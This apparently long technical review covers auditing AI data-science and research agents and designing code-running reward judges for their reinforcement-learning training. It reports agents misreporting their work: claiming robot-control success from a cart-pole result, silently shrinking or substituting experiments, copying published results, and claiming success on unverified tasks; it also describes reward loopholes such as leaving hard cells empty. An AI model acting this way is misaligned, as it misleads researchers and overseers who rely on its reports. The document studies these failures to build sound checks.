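| | DS-STAR | RADAR | RADAR without checks | RADAR without early inspection |
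|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 48.4 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| DA-Code | 46.4 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 48.9 |
| DABStep | 32.9 | 52.4 | 42.2 | 44.2 |
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 | 377 | 409 |

RADAR made 29% fewer silent errors than DS-STAR. The number of runs that delivered nothing also fell, from 84 to 24, which suggests that agents usually fixed a rejected operation instead of giving up. The checks account for only part of the improvement. Removing them, along with the warnings and automatic repairs, added 88 silent errors, while removing the early inspection of the data added 120.

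Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The difference makes sense, because a row count can expose a bad merge, whereas a query about the wrong group of customers is still valid. RADAR's checks would also miss both mistakes in the gene example. The "batch" column exists, so comparing samples by batch causes no conflict, and counting p-values below 0.05 is a valid operation.

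### Experiments that no longer test the claim

An agent can also write correct code for the wrong experiment. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning methods, one attempt per method. It reports that 93% of the runs (about 28) executed successfully. Only 13 passed the audit, so at least 15 runs executed successfully but did not pass.

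The problems are failures of fidelity, meaning the agent's experiment differed from the one it was supposed to carry out. A run could have several such failures.

| Failure of fidelity | Runs, of 30 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | No results on the main test set for an object detector |
| Unreported change to the data or training | 6 | A summarization model trained from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of starting from its pretrained version |
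| Core method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | Comparison methods placed in a queue but never run |
| Conclusion that the reduced setting can't support | 4 | An image model judged inferior after training on far less data than it needs |
| Scores saved under unexpected names | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

Some of these categories are much more serious than others. A misnamed score is a formatting problem, and an incomplete experiment does little harm if it is reported as incomplete. Without those two categories, 12 of the 30 runs (40%) still had a problem, compared with 57% across all categories.

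One of the worst cases involved a method for training controllers for simulated robots. All nine robot runs crashed. The agent had also run the method on a much simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and in its report it used that result to claim success at robot control.

With the summarization model, one failure led to another. The agent couldn't download the pretrained version, so it trained a new model for three passes over the reduced dataset. That model scored 32% below one older competitor and 55% below another, reversing the original paper's ranking. The scores may have been accurate, but they measured how quickly an untrained model learns, not whether the pretraining works.

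Yu and colleagues also describe an agent that replaced a failed text generator with simple string matching, much as the Kaggle agent searched for phrases instead of using machine learning. Their appendix gives a different account, in which the document search failed and the generator answered from memory. The generator was then right 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. In both accounts, the experiment no longer tested the intended method.

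### How the fidelity audit found them

Before each run, a language model wrote a contract listing the original paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods, essential components and expected scores. In the contract for a text-search method, the right passage was expected to appear in the top 20 results 78% of the time. Anything from 73% to 80% was acceptable, and the method also had to beat an older one. The contract limited the agent to a laptop graphics card and 18 hours of computing.

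The contract separates acceptable ways to use fewer computing resources from harmful ones. An agent that runs out of memory may process fewer images at a time, which leaves the experiment essentially unchanged, but shrinking the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side would break the contract.

Three checks follow the run. A program looks for the expected datasets and methods in the file of scores. Claude then reads the agent's report and decides whether the results support the claims fully, partly or not at all. Finally, another program searches the code for the essential components. In their main text, Yu and colleagues describe stricter versions of the two programmed checks that also compare the scores and the code's structure, but their pseudocode mainly checks that the required items are present. A component that the agent defined but never used could pass that search.

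A program assigns the categories by searching for specific phrases. It treats "substituted" and "never started" as signs of a missing method, and "from scratch" as a sign of an unreported change in training. The program can miss a substitution that the agent conceals, and it can wrongly flag an honest report on a method that is meant to be trained from scratch. The count of 17 flawed runs could therefore be too high or too low.

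The agent made these changes even though it had the contract from the start and worked inside a system designed to prevent shortcuts. The tight computing limits probably contributed, because an agent that can't finish an experiment in time has to stop it early, shrink it or ask for more resources.

### What ran and what the log reports

An auditor who reads only the agent's report has to trust that the report is accurate. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. They found released code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace records what the program did.

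Reading an agent's code cannot confirm that the agent ran it. An agent can write a sound analysis, never run it, and report a number copied from the paper it was meant to reproduce. Only a trace or a fresh run would show that the number came from somewhere else. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results passed verification.

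Even an accurate log can be incomplete. Experiment-tracking software records only the steps that pass through it, so a file edited outside it leaves no entry. Nobody has to compare the log with the final report, either. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that logs record actions and outputs but not why an agent made a choice or how the evidence supports a claim. In the gene rollout, a complete log would show the agent counting p-values below 0.05, but not whether it had forgotten the correction or decided against it.

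Differences between a log and the actual run also matter for training, because a reward computed from a summary of a rollout can credit work that the agent never did. Ding and colleagues describe Polar, a system that avoids this by reconstructing the exact text of each rollout and computing the reward from it. This makes the reward faithful to what happened but doesn't improve its definition of success.

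Outsiders can rarely examine how the reward is defined. According to Ding and colleagues, developers who release a research agent typically provide the trained model and its data, but not a reward specification that others could rerun. They describe this as a general pattern and give no percentage. Without the specification, an auditor who finds that an agent shrinks its datasets without reporting it can't tell whether training rewarded that behaviour.

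### A harness that keeps its own record

One response is to take the record-keeping away from the agent. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes software that surrounds a scientific coding agent and has four parts:

- a collection of scientific tools in isolated containers, each fixed to a known version
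- cloud computing that can run simulations at the scale of the original paper
- a permanent log of every action
- a verifier that starts without the agent's conversation history and can use a different language model

The paper names three failures that the harness targets. An agent may read the documentation and then ignore it when writing code, invent plausible data when an outside source returns an error, or use a simplified method without mentioning it. Cloud computing addresses one cause of the third failure, since an agent with enough resources has less reason to shrink the experiment. A separate verifier is less likely to share the agent's assumptions, although two language models can still miss the same errors.

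The researchers applied the harness to reproductions of published work, including a component that directs light and a simulation of airflow in a data centre. Three case studies can show that such a system is workable, but not how many errors it would prevent. The paper cites the 42% experiment-failure rate of an earlier research agent, Sakana's AI Scientist, as part of its motivation, but that figure comes from a separate evaluation and doesn't measure the harness.

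### Grading a reproduction cell by cell

When published results are available, a program can grade an agent's work without relying on the agent's own report. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 papers in economics and political science that other researchers had successfully reproduced. The agent received the data, a description of the methods and the results tables with the numbers removed. It had to write its own code and fill in the tables.

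Hiding the published results was necessary because agents in early trials often copied them when they could. Kohler and colleagues also scanned the logs for access to forbidden files and used a small language model to check for results typed directly into the code. The model flagged 42 of 335 runs as possible cases. Those runs earned lower grades on average than the others, so typing in results doesn't seem to explain the agents' successes.

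Each filled cell gets a grade from A (within 2% of the original value) to E (at least 60% off or the wrong sign), and an empty cell gets an F. The best of seven combinations of model and agent software matched the sign of 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, and the worst matched 75%. Always guessing a positive sign would have matched 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the usual margin for a 95% confidence interval. But no agent averaged an A or a B on more than about 60% of its tables.

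This kind of grading is repeatable and easy to inspect, which makes it attractive as a reward. It would need changes first, because the average for a table leaves out empty cells. Suppose an A is worth 5 points and an E is worth 1. An agent that fills four cells and earns A, A, E and E averages 3, or a C. If it leaves the last two cells empty, its average rises to 5, or an A. An agent trained on this grade could learn to skip difficult calculations. Counting empty cells as zero would remove that incentive.

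The comparison can also reject good work. Many of the largest discrepancies came from differences in units, such as a paper reporting dollars when its data was in cents. In other cases, the paper left out information the agent needed. One paper didn't mention that a code of 200 stood for Democrats in its dataset, and one agent guessed 200 while another guessed 100. A reward would favor the first agent for a lucky guess, although it might be better to report the ambiguity.

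### What the rates can't show about training

None of these audits shows that a reward caused the failures it found. DS-STAR and RADAR are built around a general-purpose language model that nobody trained on the benchmark scores used in the audit. The same is true of the agents in the fidelity and social-science audits. An agent may shrink a dataset because its earlier training rewarded code that finished, because people often do so in the code it learned from, or because it had only a laptop graphics card.

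To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, then audit each copy's work without knowing which reward it was trained on. Ma's comparison of statistical errors under different rewards came closest, but the error rates were too low and too similar to distinguish between the explanations.

The rates also depend on the auditor. Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 trace the agents' discrepancies to their sources, such as a mistake by the agent or an omission in the paper. GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% of 334 discrepancies to the agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% of the same set to it. When two researchers independently reviewed 27 of GPT-5.4's judgments, they gave different verdicts on the source in 14 cases, mostly because one of them answered "unsure" more often.

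The system was much more reliable at finding discrepancies than at identifying their source. The 27 judgments were part of a review of 53 discrepancies that the system had flagged. Reviewers confirmed that 49 of the 53 were real, but agreed with the system about the source of only 33 of those 49. The evidence is therefore stronger for penalizing an agent for a wrong number than for penalizing it as the source of the error.

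An agent's results can also vary from run to run. When Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat their work on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the matched coefficients changed by more than 1.96 standard errors. Most table grades barely changed, so the overall results were more stable than individual coefficients. Yu and colleagues audited only one run per method, so their audit can't show whether an agent would make the same substitution again.

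### Which failures another check could catch

Many of these failures leave evidence that a program could find, provided that someone has decided in advance what to look for.

| Failure | Possible execution check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Tables merged without a pairing rule | Compare the row counts before and after | Whether the pairing fits the question |
| Smaller dataset or shorter training | Count the rows and training steps, and compare them with the plan | Whether a smaller experiment can still test the claim |
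| Missing comparison | Look for a completed run of each required method | Whether the comparison is fair |
| Reported number that no run produced | Run the code again and compare | Whether the number measures the right thing |
| Missing correction for many tests | Shuffle the group labels and repeat the analysis | Which tests belong together |

The plan has to be fixed before the run and stored where the agent can't change it. Otherwise, the agent can replace the target with an easier one and meet it without faking anything. Ding and colleagues call this stopping at a weaker target. Releasing the code doesn't expose the substitution, because the easier experiment really did run.

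*FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) counts two kinds of mismatch as fabrication. The first is between the reported results and those obtained by running the code, which a program can often detect. The second is between the method described in the paper and the method in the code, and detecting it requires someone to understand both. *Scientist One*, another audit of AI-written research, applied four integrity checks to 60 papers from four systems and found at least one kind of failure in every system used for comparison.

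The hardest failures to catch are correct results with wrong explanations. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper from ICML 2026, examines 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. The main model reached a right-looking result through faulty reasoning in 4 of 20 attempts, and two other models did so in 4 of 8 attempts between them. Grading against a reference answer would have rewarded all eight of these attempts.

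The reasoning in these analyses failed when conditions changed, so a program could expose some of the errors by repeating the analysis in a different simulation. Someone who understands the physics would still have to choose conditions under which the right and wrong explanations predict different results. In one attempt, the agent rejected a misleading hint because the data contradicted it, but then justified its own choice of measurement with a physical argument that the same data contradicted.

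## Running the checks in batches during training

A trainer needs a score for every step of every rollout before it can update the model, so it can't spend as long on each check as an auditor can on one finished analysis. Ma gives this as the reason for using a small, four-billion-parameter judge that runs on the training GPU. Sending each step to a large commercial model would have been too slow and too expensive.

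A judge that only reads needs little more than that GPU, but one that runs code also needs somewhere to run its probes for dozens of steps at once, with the agent's data already in place.

### One pass through the loop

Ma's agent makes six attempts at a task, with up to ten steps in each, so the judge may have 60 steps to score before each update. If it runs code, one pass through the loop goes like this:

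1. The judge reads the 60 steps and writes a probe for each one. It sees the question and the agent's work up to that step, but nothing later. A GPU can write many probes together much faster than one after another.
2. The system starts a separate kernel for each probe and gives it the data file and the agent's variables as they stood just after that step.
3. The probes run side by side on ordinary processors. The system stops any probe that exceeds its limit on time or memory.
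4. The system cuts each output to a maximum length and returns it to the judge, attached to the right step.
5. The judge writes another probe or gives a score.
6. A parser, a small program that looks for the score in the judge's text, passes the number to the trainer.

For the last step of the gene rollout, a probe could multiply the stored p-values by 20,000 and count how many remain below 0.05. It would probably print 0, whereas the agent reported 1,012, so the judge should give the step a low score. But this works only if the kernel contains the p-values. In an empty kernel, the probe would raise a NameError, Python's error for an undefined variable, and the judge might attribute the error to the agent.

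A probe must also read the variables as they were at the step it checks. Suppose another agent stores uncorrected p-values in step three and overwrites them with corrected ones in step four. If a probe of step three ran after the rollout ended, it would read the corrected values, and its result would describe the wrong step.

The fourth stage also needs care, because a probe that prints a table of 20,000 genes could fill the judge's entire input. Jin and colleagues face the same problem with the output their agent reads, so they limit each type of output to 1,200 characters. They keep the end of normal output and the beginning of error messages, which they consider the most useful parts for debugging.

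### Why SciencePRM's probes never ran

Ma wrote two versions of this process. In the fast version, the judge writes its reasoning, a probe, a score and a summary in a single response. The parser extracts the score, but the system never runs the probe. In the other version, the judge stops after writing the probe, the system runs it in a fresh kernel, and the judge reads the real output before scoring.

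The second version had three problems. Ma had trained a separate judge for it that needed some output before scoring. When prompted for a score in a single turn, this judge gave none that the parser could read, so it couldn't replace the fast judge. The first program for running the probes handled them one at a time and was too slow to finish within the job's time limit. Ma then wrote a batched program, but by the time of the report it had passed only tests that used a stand-in for the judge.

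Tests with a stand-in judge are a sensible start because they can confirm that 60 probes go out, 60 outputs come back and each output reaches the right step. But the stand-in returns text that the programmer wrote in advance, so these tests can't show whether the real judge writes probes that run or gives a readable score after seeing their output.

Every score that Ma reports for the learned judge, whether used in training or to choose among eight finished attempts, therefore came from the fast version. The chosen attempts' success rate of 45.8% is evidence that a judge can pick good analyses by reading them, but it doesn't measure the value of running probes. The unfinished code didn't affect the written validity rules, because they inspect the agent's live variables directly.

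### From 24.66 seconds to 3.30

Qiu and colleagues got a code-running judge, DataPRM, to work during training. They timed DataPRM and two other judges per sample, then timed DataPRM again after building a system that runs many checks in parallel.

| Judge | Parameters | Turns | Tokens | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 32 billion | 1.00 | 7,061 | 14.86 |
| Qwen3-235B, judging its own attempts | 235 billion | 3.32 | 25,283 | 194.95 |
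| DataPRM | 4 billion | 2.57 | 21,456 | 24.66 |
| DataPRM, in parallel | 4 billion | 2.57 | 21,456 | 3.30 |

Qwen3-235B took nearly eight times as long as DataPRM but used only 18% more tokens and 29% more turns. Most of the extra time probably came from running a much larger model, which supports the decision to use a small judge.

The parallel system gives each check its own isolated file system. It also uses what Qiu and colleagues call "lightweight string-based context tracking", which probably means storing earlier code as text instead of keeping live variables. They don't report how much each change contributed.

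Running checks in parallel does little to shorten any single check, because the judge needs each probe's output to write the next one. The 3.30 seconds is therefore probably the total time divided by the number of samples. If each check still took 24.66 seconds, the system must have been running seven or eight at a time.

Qiu and colleagues also don't define "sample". One step of a rollout is the most likely meaning. GenPRM is a step judge and took exactly one turn per sample, and DataPRM's average of 2.57 turns would be too few to check each step of a typical rollout separately. On this assumption, the cost of judging a training run of Ma's size is easy to estimate:

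6 rollouts × 10 steps × 60 updates = 3,600 steps

There are also 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the seconds per step equal the hours per run. Judging would take about 24.7 hours one step at a time and 3.3 hours in parallel. Parallel judging would cut the wait for a single update from about 25 minutes to just over three. If a sample were a whole rollout, judging for the run would take 2.5 hours sequentially or 20 minutes in parallel.

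The next table applies the same two speeds to other amounts of work. The last row uses the settings of Qiao and colleagues, who trained on 32 tasks per update, with four rollouts per task, for about 350 updates. The average of four steps per rollout is an assumption.

| Work to judge | Steps | One at a time | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run of Ma's size | 3,600 | 24.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
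| The same run with three random seeds | 10,800 | 74 hours | 9.9 hours |
| Choosing among eight attempts at 24 tasks | 1,920 | 13.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| One training run of Qiao and colleagues' size | 179,200 | 51 days | 6.8 days |

These are rough estimates. The first three rows are too high because they assume that every rollout uses all ten steps, and all four assume that another judge would be as fast as DataPRM was on its developers' machines. They still show how a serial loop could exceed a job's time limit, although Ma doesn't say what the limit was.

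The last row suggests that 3.30 seconds per step is fast enough for a course project but slow for a larger run. Qiao and colleagues completed each of their training experiments within two days on eight GPUs. Judging every step at that rate would take more than three times as long as the experiment itself, so a trainer at that scale would need to run more checks at once or check only some of the steps.

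### What an overhead of 1.3 times covers

Jin and colleagues report a much smaller overhead. Their reward for building a graph of evidence adds at most about 30% to the total for rollouts rewarded only for the final answer. But this overhead comes from a language model that reads the agent's inferences and doesn't run any code.

The number of calls to this model for each task is:

N × (I + 1)

Checking N rollouts with I inferences each takes N × (I + 1) model calls, including one call per rollout to judge the final answer. Eight rollouts with five inferences each therefore take 48 calls, compared with eight if the model judged only the answers. Jin and colleagues attribute the low overhead to batching the calls and using a small model.

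Their reward also includes the share of code steps that ran without an error. Computing this share takes almost no extra work, because the agent has to run its code anyway and the trainer only has to record the result. The figure of 1.3 is therefore a reasonable guide to the overhead of adding a small reading judge, and probes would add to that overhead.

### Giving each probe the right variables

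There are several ways to give a probe the agent's variables, and each has a different cost.

| Method | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the probe in the agent's own kernel | Almost none | The probe changes a variable that the agent needs later |
| Copy the running kernel | Memory for each copy | Open files and database connections may not work in the copy |
| Save the variables to disk and load them into a new kernel | Time to write and read the data | Python can't save every kind of object |
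| Run the earlier code again in a new kernel | Processor time, which grows with each step | The code may not produce the same variables again |

Ma's validity rules use the first method, which is safe because the rules only read the variables' type, shape and range. A learned judge can write any code, including code that changes the data, so Ma planned to run the judge's probes in a fresh kernel. This protects the agent's work, but a fresh kernel starts without the agent's variables.

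Copying the kernel can take a lot of memory. A table of 20,000 genes and 5,000 cells, at eight bytes per number, takes 800 megabytes, so 60 full copies would need 48 gigabytes. Operating systems can reduce this by letting a copy share the original's memory until one of them changes something. A probe that only counts p-values would then use very little extra memory, while one that normalised the whole table in place would need its own 800 megabytes.

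Qiao and colleagues chose the last method, mainly to save memory, but it uses more processor time. Over ten steps, the system runs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pieces of code instead of ten. If each piece takes ten seconds, the rollout needs 550 seconds of computing instead of 100, and one probe per step would add at least another 550. Running the code in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computing time.

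Rerunning code worked well for their data because they kept only spreadsheets with 20 to 1,000 rows, which Python can load and process almost instantly. It would be much less practical for a dataset that takes ten minutes to load and normalise. In that case, the system could save the variables after the slow step and rerun only the code after it.

Jin and colleagues also rely on rerunning code to trace a claim back to the data. They considered keeping a complete record of how each variable depends on the others, but decided it wasn't worth the effort because the record would have had to follow every change that Python's data libraries make to a table in place. Their system stores the original files and the code in order, so anyone can recover a variable by running the code up to the point that created it.

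### Keeping rollouts apart

All the rollouts in a GRPO group attempt the same task, so they are likely to use the same file names. If two agents both save their gene lists as "results.csv" in a shared folder, the second overwrites the first without an error message. A probe of the first agent's work would then read the second agent's list, and the judge could reward one agent for what the other did. Separate file systems prevent this, but they take some disk space and time to set up.

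Ma's agent runs its code in the same process as the trainer. This is fast and lets the rules inspect live variables easily, but code that uses up all the memory could crash the whole training run. The code could also, in principle, read or change the trainer's variables, including reference answers. Ma considers this safe only because the data is small and controlled.

Qiao and colleagues take more precautions. They run each rollout in its own environment, limit its processor time and memory, and reject code that contains insecure function calls before running it. Their system also installs missing Python packages automatically so that the agent doesn't fail because of a missing library. However, rollouts could differ if a package changes during training. Fixing the version of each package in advance would avoid that.

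Different scientific tasks often need different software, and two packages may require incompatible versions of a third. NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning* describes NeMo Gym, which puts each training environment behind its own web interface. A molecular-cloning task and a data-analysis task can then run at the same time with different software. The drawback is that every action and result must be sent between programs as a message.

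### When a timeout looks like a mistake

A program may exceed its time limit because it is stuck in an endless loop, uses a sound but slow method, or is running on a busy machine. Only the first is clearly the agent's fault. If every timeout counts as a failure, the reward will sometimes penalize good work.

Running more checks at once can make this worse. Suppose 60 probes each need 20 seconds of processor time, and the limit is 30 seconds. They would all finish if run one at a time. If all 60 start together on a machine with 16 processor cores, they share the cores and each takes about 75 seconds, so every probe times out. The judge then gets no evidence about any step, even though the agent's work and the probes haven't changed.

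One remedy is to limit processor time, as Qiao and colleagues do, as well as elapsed time. A probe doesn't use up processor time while it waits for its turn. But neither does a program waiting for a website that never responds, so the system still needs a limit on elapsed time, which can be much looser.

A time limit on a whole task can also be tighter than it looks. When Jin and colleagues generated training examples, they allowed 120 seconds for each piece of code, and 400 seconds and up to 50 turns for each task. An attempt that used all 50 turns would average at most eight seconds per turn. Three pieces of code that each ran for nearly 120 seconds would use almost 360 of the 400 seconds.

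The system should also record timeouts separately from wrong results. Edison Scientific, which builds research agents, uses a framework called Aviary for its training environments. According to NVIDIA, an Aviary environment can signal that a task has ended or that it was cut short. A trainer could use this signal to retry a step that was cut off, or leave it out.

Qiu and colleagues took the second approach when they prepared DataPRM's training examples. They removed timeouts and broken files because these aren't errors of analysis. The labelling for Sci-PRM did the opposite and counted any call longer than 300 seconds as unsound.

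Discarding steps whose checks time out is riskier during reinforcement learning than when preparing examples. An agent whose work is too slow to check would escape a low score, and training could reinforce whatever made it slow. It would be safer to retry the check once on a less busy machine with a longer limit. If it times out again, the step would get the average score for its group, which neither rewards nor punishes it much. Retries would add little to the total computing time as long as timeouts are rare. Time limits on the agent's own code also create a bias toward fast programs.

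### Getting the same result twice

NVIDIA describes rewards from running code as "objective and repeatable". Checking in batches can make them less repeatable, especially if the system rebuilds the agent's variables by rerunning its code.

Rerunning an agent's code can change the result. Suppose an agent picks 1,000 cells at random and finds 212 genes that differ. When the system reruns the code to prepare a probe, it picks a different 1,000 cells and finds 205. A check that compares the agent's claim with the new result would flag a mismatch, although the agent reported its own result accurately. Rerunning code that changes files can cause a similar problem. If step two deletes the first ten rows of a file and saves it, running step two again deletes ten more.

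Fixing the random seed usually solves the first problem, and starting each rerun from a clean copy of the original files solves the second. Ma's system also records the seed, settings and code version for every rollout, which adds almost no overhead and makes odd scores easier to investigate.

Jin and colleagues' system has a feature that could catch the remaining differences. Whenever the agent turns a variable into a claim, the system saves the variable's current value. After rerunning the code, a program could compare the new values with the saved ones. If they differ, the rerun has failed to recreate the agent's work, and the system shouldn't use the probe's result. Jin and colleagues save these values to make claims traceable and don't describe using them this way.

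The judge can introduce variation even when the code is perfectly repeatable. Qiu and colleagues run DataPRM with a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model choose its words partly at random. The same step can therefore get a different probe on a second run, and perhaps a different score. In GRPO, these differences matter most when rollouts are otherwise equally good, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies them. Averaging three judgments per step would reduce the variation but raise the earlier estimate from 3.3 hours to 9.9. Setting the temperature to zero adds no time, but a judge that misses a mistake would then miss it almost every time.

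### Processors that wait for each other

The judge and the agent need a GPU to write text, while most data-analysis code runs on CPUs. A simple loop alternates between writing text and running code, so one type of processor sits idle while the other works.

A single slow probe can delay the whole batch. Suppose 59 of 60 probes finish in five seconds and the last takes a minute. If the loop waits for all of them before returning any output to the judge, the other 59 kernels are idle for 55 seconds, and overall the kernels are busy only about 10% of the time. The judge may then request another round of probes, which could be delayed in the same way.

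Qiao and colleagues avoid this by letting each rollout proceed at its own pace. While one agent's code runs, the model writes the next step for another. They did this partly for stability, because many rollouts loading files and running code at once can use up the memory and crash the environment. Staggering them spreads out the demand. Qiu and colleagues do something similar for rewards, so DataPRM can score some rollouts while others are still in progress. Neither paper measures how much time this saves.

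NeMo Gym applies the same idea by dividing the work among three kinds of server. One runs the language model, another runs the tools and the checks, and a third manages the conversation between them. The third can send requests to the other two without waiting for each reply, and a developer can add machines to whichever part is slowest. NVIDIA's article gives no measurements of how well this works at scale. Its only timing is from a demonstration in which an agent with a calculator solved five school mathematics problems in 18 seconds.

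This kind of scheduling is limited because GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average, so it can't calculate any of the advantages until it has the last reward in the group. A trainer can work on other groups in the meantime, or start the next update with the groups that are ready. If it starts the update, the late rollouts then come from a slightly older version of the model and are a less accurate guide to how the current version behaves.

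Edison Scientific is training an agent that analyses biological data by editing one notebook cell at a time. The notebook can become too long for the model to read along with the full history, so, according to NVIDIA, the company shows the agent only the original instruction, its previous actions and the current notebook. The company also forms GRPO groups from individual steps instead of whole rollouts, so each step can receive its own reward.

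For the comparison to be fair, the steps in a group should start from the same point. If one step loads a file and another corrects p-values, the difference between their rewards is a poor measure of how well the agent did either. The agent could produce comparable steps by trying several versions of the same next step. Each version would then need its own copy of the notebook and its variables, so the problem of copying kernels would arise for the agent as well as for the judge. NVIDIA doesn't explain how Edison Scientific handles this.

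### Scores that the parser can't read

Even if every probe runs perfectly, the trainer gets nothing useful unless the judge ends with a score in the expected format. Ma's system gives a step 0 if the parser can't find a score. This happened on 98% of rollouts with the baseline judge and about 17% of the time with the biology judge.

The 17% failure rate matters because a sound step earns about 0.19 points if the parser can read its score and nothing if it can't. An unsound step with a readable score earns only 0.03 to 0.05 points less than a sound one. A formatting mistake by the judge therefore lowers the reward about four to six times as much as a scientific mistake by the agent.

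If each step independently has a 17% chance of getting an unreadable score, a ten-step rollout has an 84% chance of containing at least one. Unreadable scores alone could easily give two equally good rollouts different rewards. Random failures average out over many updates, but they slow learning. If failures are more common for some kinds of step, such as long or unusual ones, the agent would learn to avoid those steps.

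The simplest remedy is to call the judge again. If failures are independent, one retry reduces the rate from 17% to about 3%, and a second reduces it to 0.5%, for about 20% more calls in total. The baseline judge, however, would still have failed on about 94% of rollouts after two retries. A system can also restrict the end of the judge's answer to one of the permitted scores. This guarantees a readable number, but it could hide a deeper problem, because a judge that was waiting for output from a probe would have to give a score without it.

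When no score is available, the trainer should treat it as missing, not as zero. Qiao and colleagues do this for a related problem on the agent's side, leaving the whole rollout out of the update if any turn contains neither valid code nor an answer. They found that such turns made training unstable. Leaving out a whole rollout wastes the computation used to produce it, and if most rollouts had unreadable scores, little would be left to train on. Leaving out only the affected steps would waste less.

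A short trial with the real judge would have revealed most of Ma's problems before training began. At 24.66 seconds each, judging 50 steps one at a time takes about 20 minutes. That is enough to discover that a judge gives no score in a single turn, or that the parser can read only 2% of its answers, and to make a first estimate of how long the full run would take.

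## How long-running code distorts and prices training

An agent can approach the same prediction task with a linear model that fits in under a second or a neural network that trains for hours. Running programs in parallel shortens the total wait, but the trainer must still decide how long to wait for the slowest ones, and this affects which programs the agent learns to write.

### A collapse in running times

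Yang and colleagues saw this effect in a Kaggle competition about an online forum where people ask strangers to buy them a pizza. Their agent had to write a program that predicts which requests succeed. The score was the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. During training, the programs' average running time fell sharply. The agent settled on logistic regression, a simple linear model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64.

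Slower programs could score slightly higher. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.65, while one that also searched for good settings took 115 seconds and scored 0.66. But another program that ran this kind of search scored only 0.52, so running times may have fallen partly because the agent learned to give up slow programs that didn't work well.

### The case for weighting by duration

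Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way a trainer collects results from many programs at once. They estimate how often program x finishes in a period of length T:

n_x ≈ π(x|s) × T / Δt_x

Here π(x|s) is the probability that the agent writes program x, and Δt_x is the program's running time. Suppose the agent is equally likely to write a program that takes 1 second and one that takes 100. In 1,000 seconds, the formula gives 500 results from the fast program and 5 from the slow one. Each result contributes one update, so the fast program has 100 times as much influence on training, even if the slow one scores higher.

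Yang and colleagues' correction multiplies each update by the program's running time, which cancels the Δt_x in the formula. They also divide by the average running time in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they prove that the corrected updates point in the right direction on average, assuming that a program's share of the results is inversely proportional to its running time.

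### Where the bias comes from

That assumption fails for the simplest kind of worker, one that picks a program, waits for it to finish and then picks another. With the two programs above, the average running time is 50.5 seconds. In 1,000 seconds the worker finishes about 20 programs, roughly ten of each kind. In the long run:

n_x ≈ π(x|s) × T / (average running time of all programs)

The divisor is now the same for every program, so the results match the agent's choices and there is no bias to correct. The original formula equates the probability of choosing a program with the share of time spent running it, but a worker that chooses both programs equally often spends 99% of its time on the slow one.

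A bias against slow programs therefore needs a further cause. Yang and colleagues mention that slow programs may often time out. Duration weighting doesn't fix this and could make it worse, because a program that times out has run up to the limit. If the timeout counts as a failure, that failure gets one of the largest weights in the batch.

A fixed collection window also causes bias. If a trainer collects results for 120 seconds and discards whatever is still running, a 115-second program counts only if it started in the first five seconds. A program that takes 121 seconds never counts, and reweighting the collected results cannot correct for its absence.

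The paper's algorithm may also bias training toward fast programs, because it starts more programs than it needs and updates the model as soon as enough of them have finished. Suppose it starts eight programs and uses the first four to finish, and each program is equally likely to be fast or slow. If at least four are fast, which happens 64% of the time, the batch contains no slow programs. On average, slow programs make up half of those started but only 14% of those used.

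This share depends on the order the programs finish in, not on how far apart they finish. The table shows how duration weighting affects the share when the fast program takes 1 second.

| Running time of the slow program | Its share of the batch | Its share after weighting by duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 14% | 24% |
| 6.3 seconds | 14% | 50% |
| 100 seconds | 14% | 94% |

The right share is 50%, and the correction achieves it only when the slow program takes 6.3 times as long as the fast one. The correction is too small when the slow program takes 2 seconds, and at 100 seconds it replaces the bias against slow programs with a stronger bias in their favor.

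The example assumes that the trainer discards unfinished programs, which the algorithm does not specify. If the trainer kept them for a later batch, slow results would make up the right share in the long run, but they would come from an older version of the model.

### When the correction goes too far

A trainer that waits for every program has no duration bias, so weighting by duration would change the goal of training. For example, a program with an advantage of +0.01 that takes 115 seconds would get a weighted advantage of 1.15, while one with an advantage of +0.5 that takes one second would get 0.5. Training would reinforce the first program more than twice as strongly as the second, even though the second is much better.

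Large weights also make the updates noisier. In a batch of 128 programs, if 127 take 1 second and one takes 100, that one program carries 44% of the total weight. If it scored well by luck, almost half of the update would reinforce luck. The weight magnifies negative advantages too, so training would move away from a low-scoring slow program faster than from a low-scoring quick one, and slowness itself isn't rewarded.

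The researchers tested the correction by training with and without it. In the example they plot, the agent trained without it settled on a linear model and scored 0.62. The agent trained with it found slower programs, such as gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees in sequence, and scored 0.67. Across their tests, the correction improved the best programs by an average of 3.85%, compared with 22% from partial credit for programs that fail partway.

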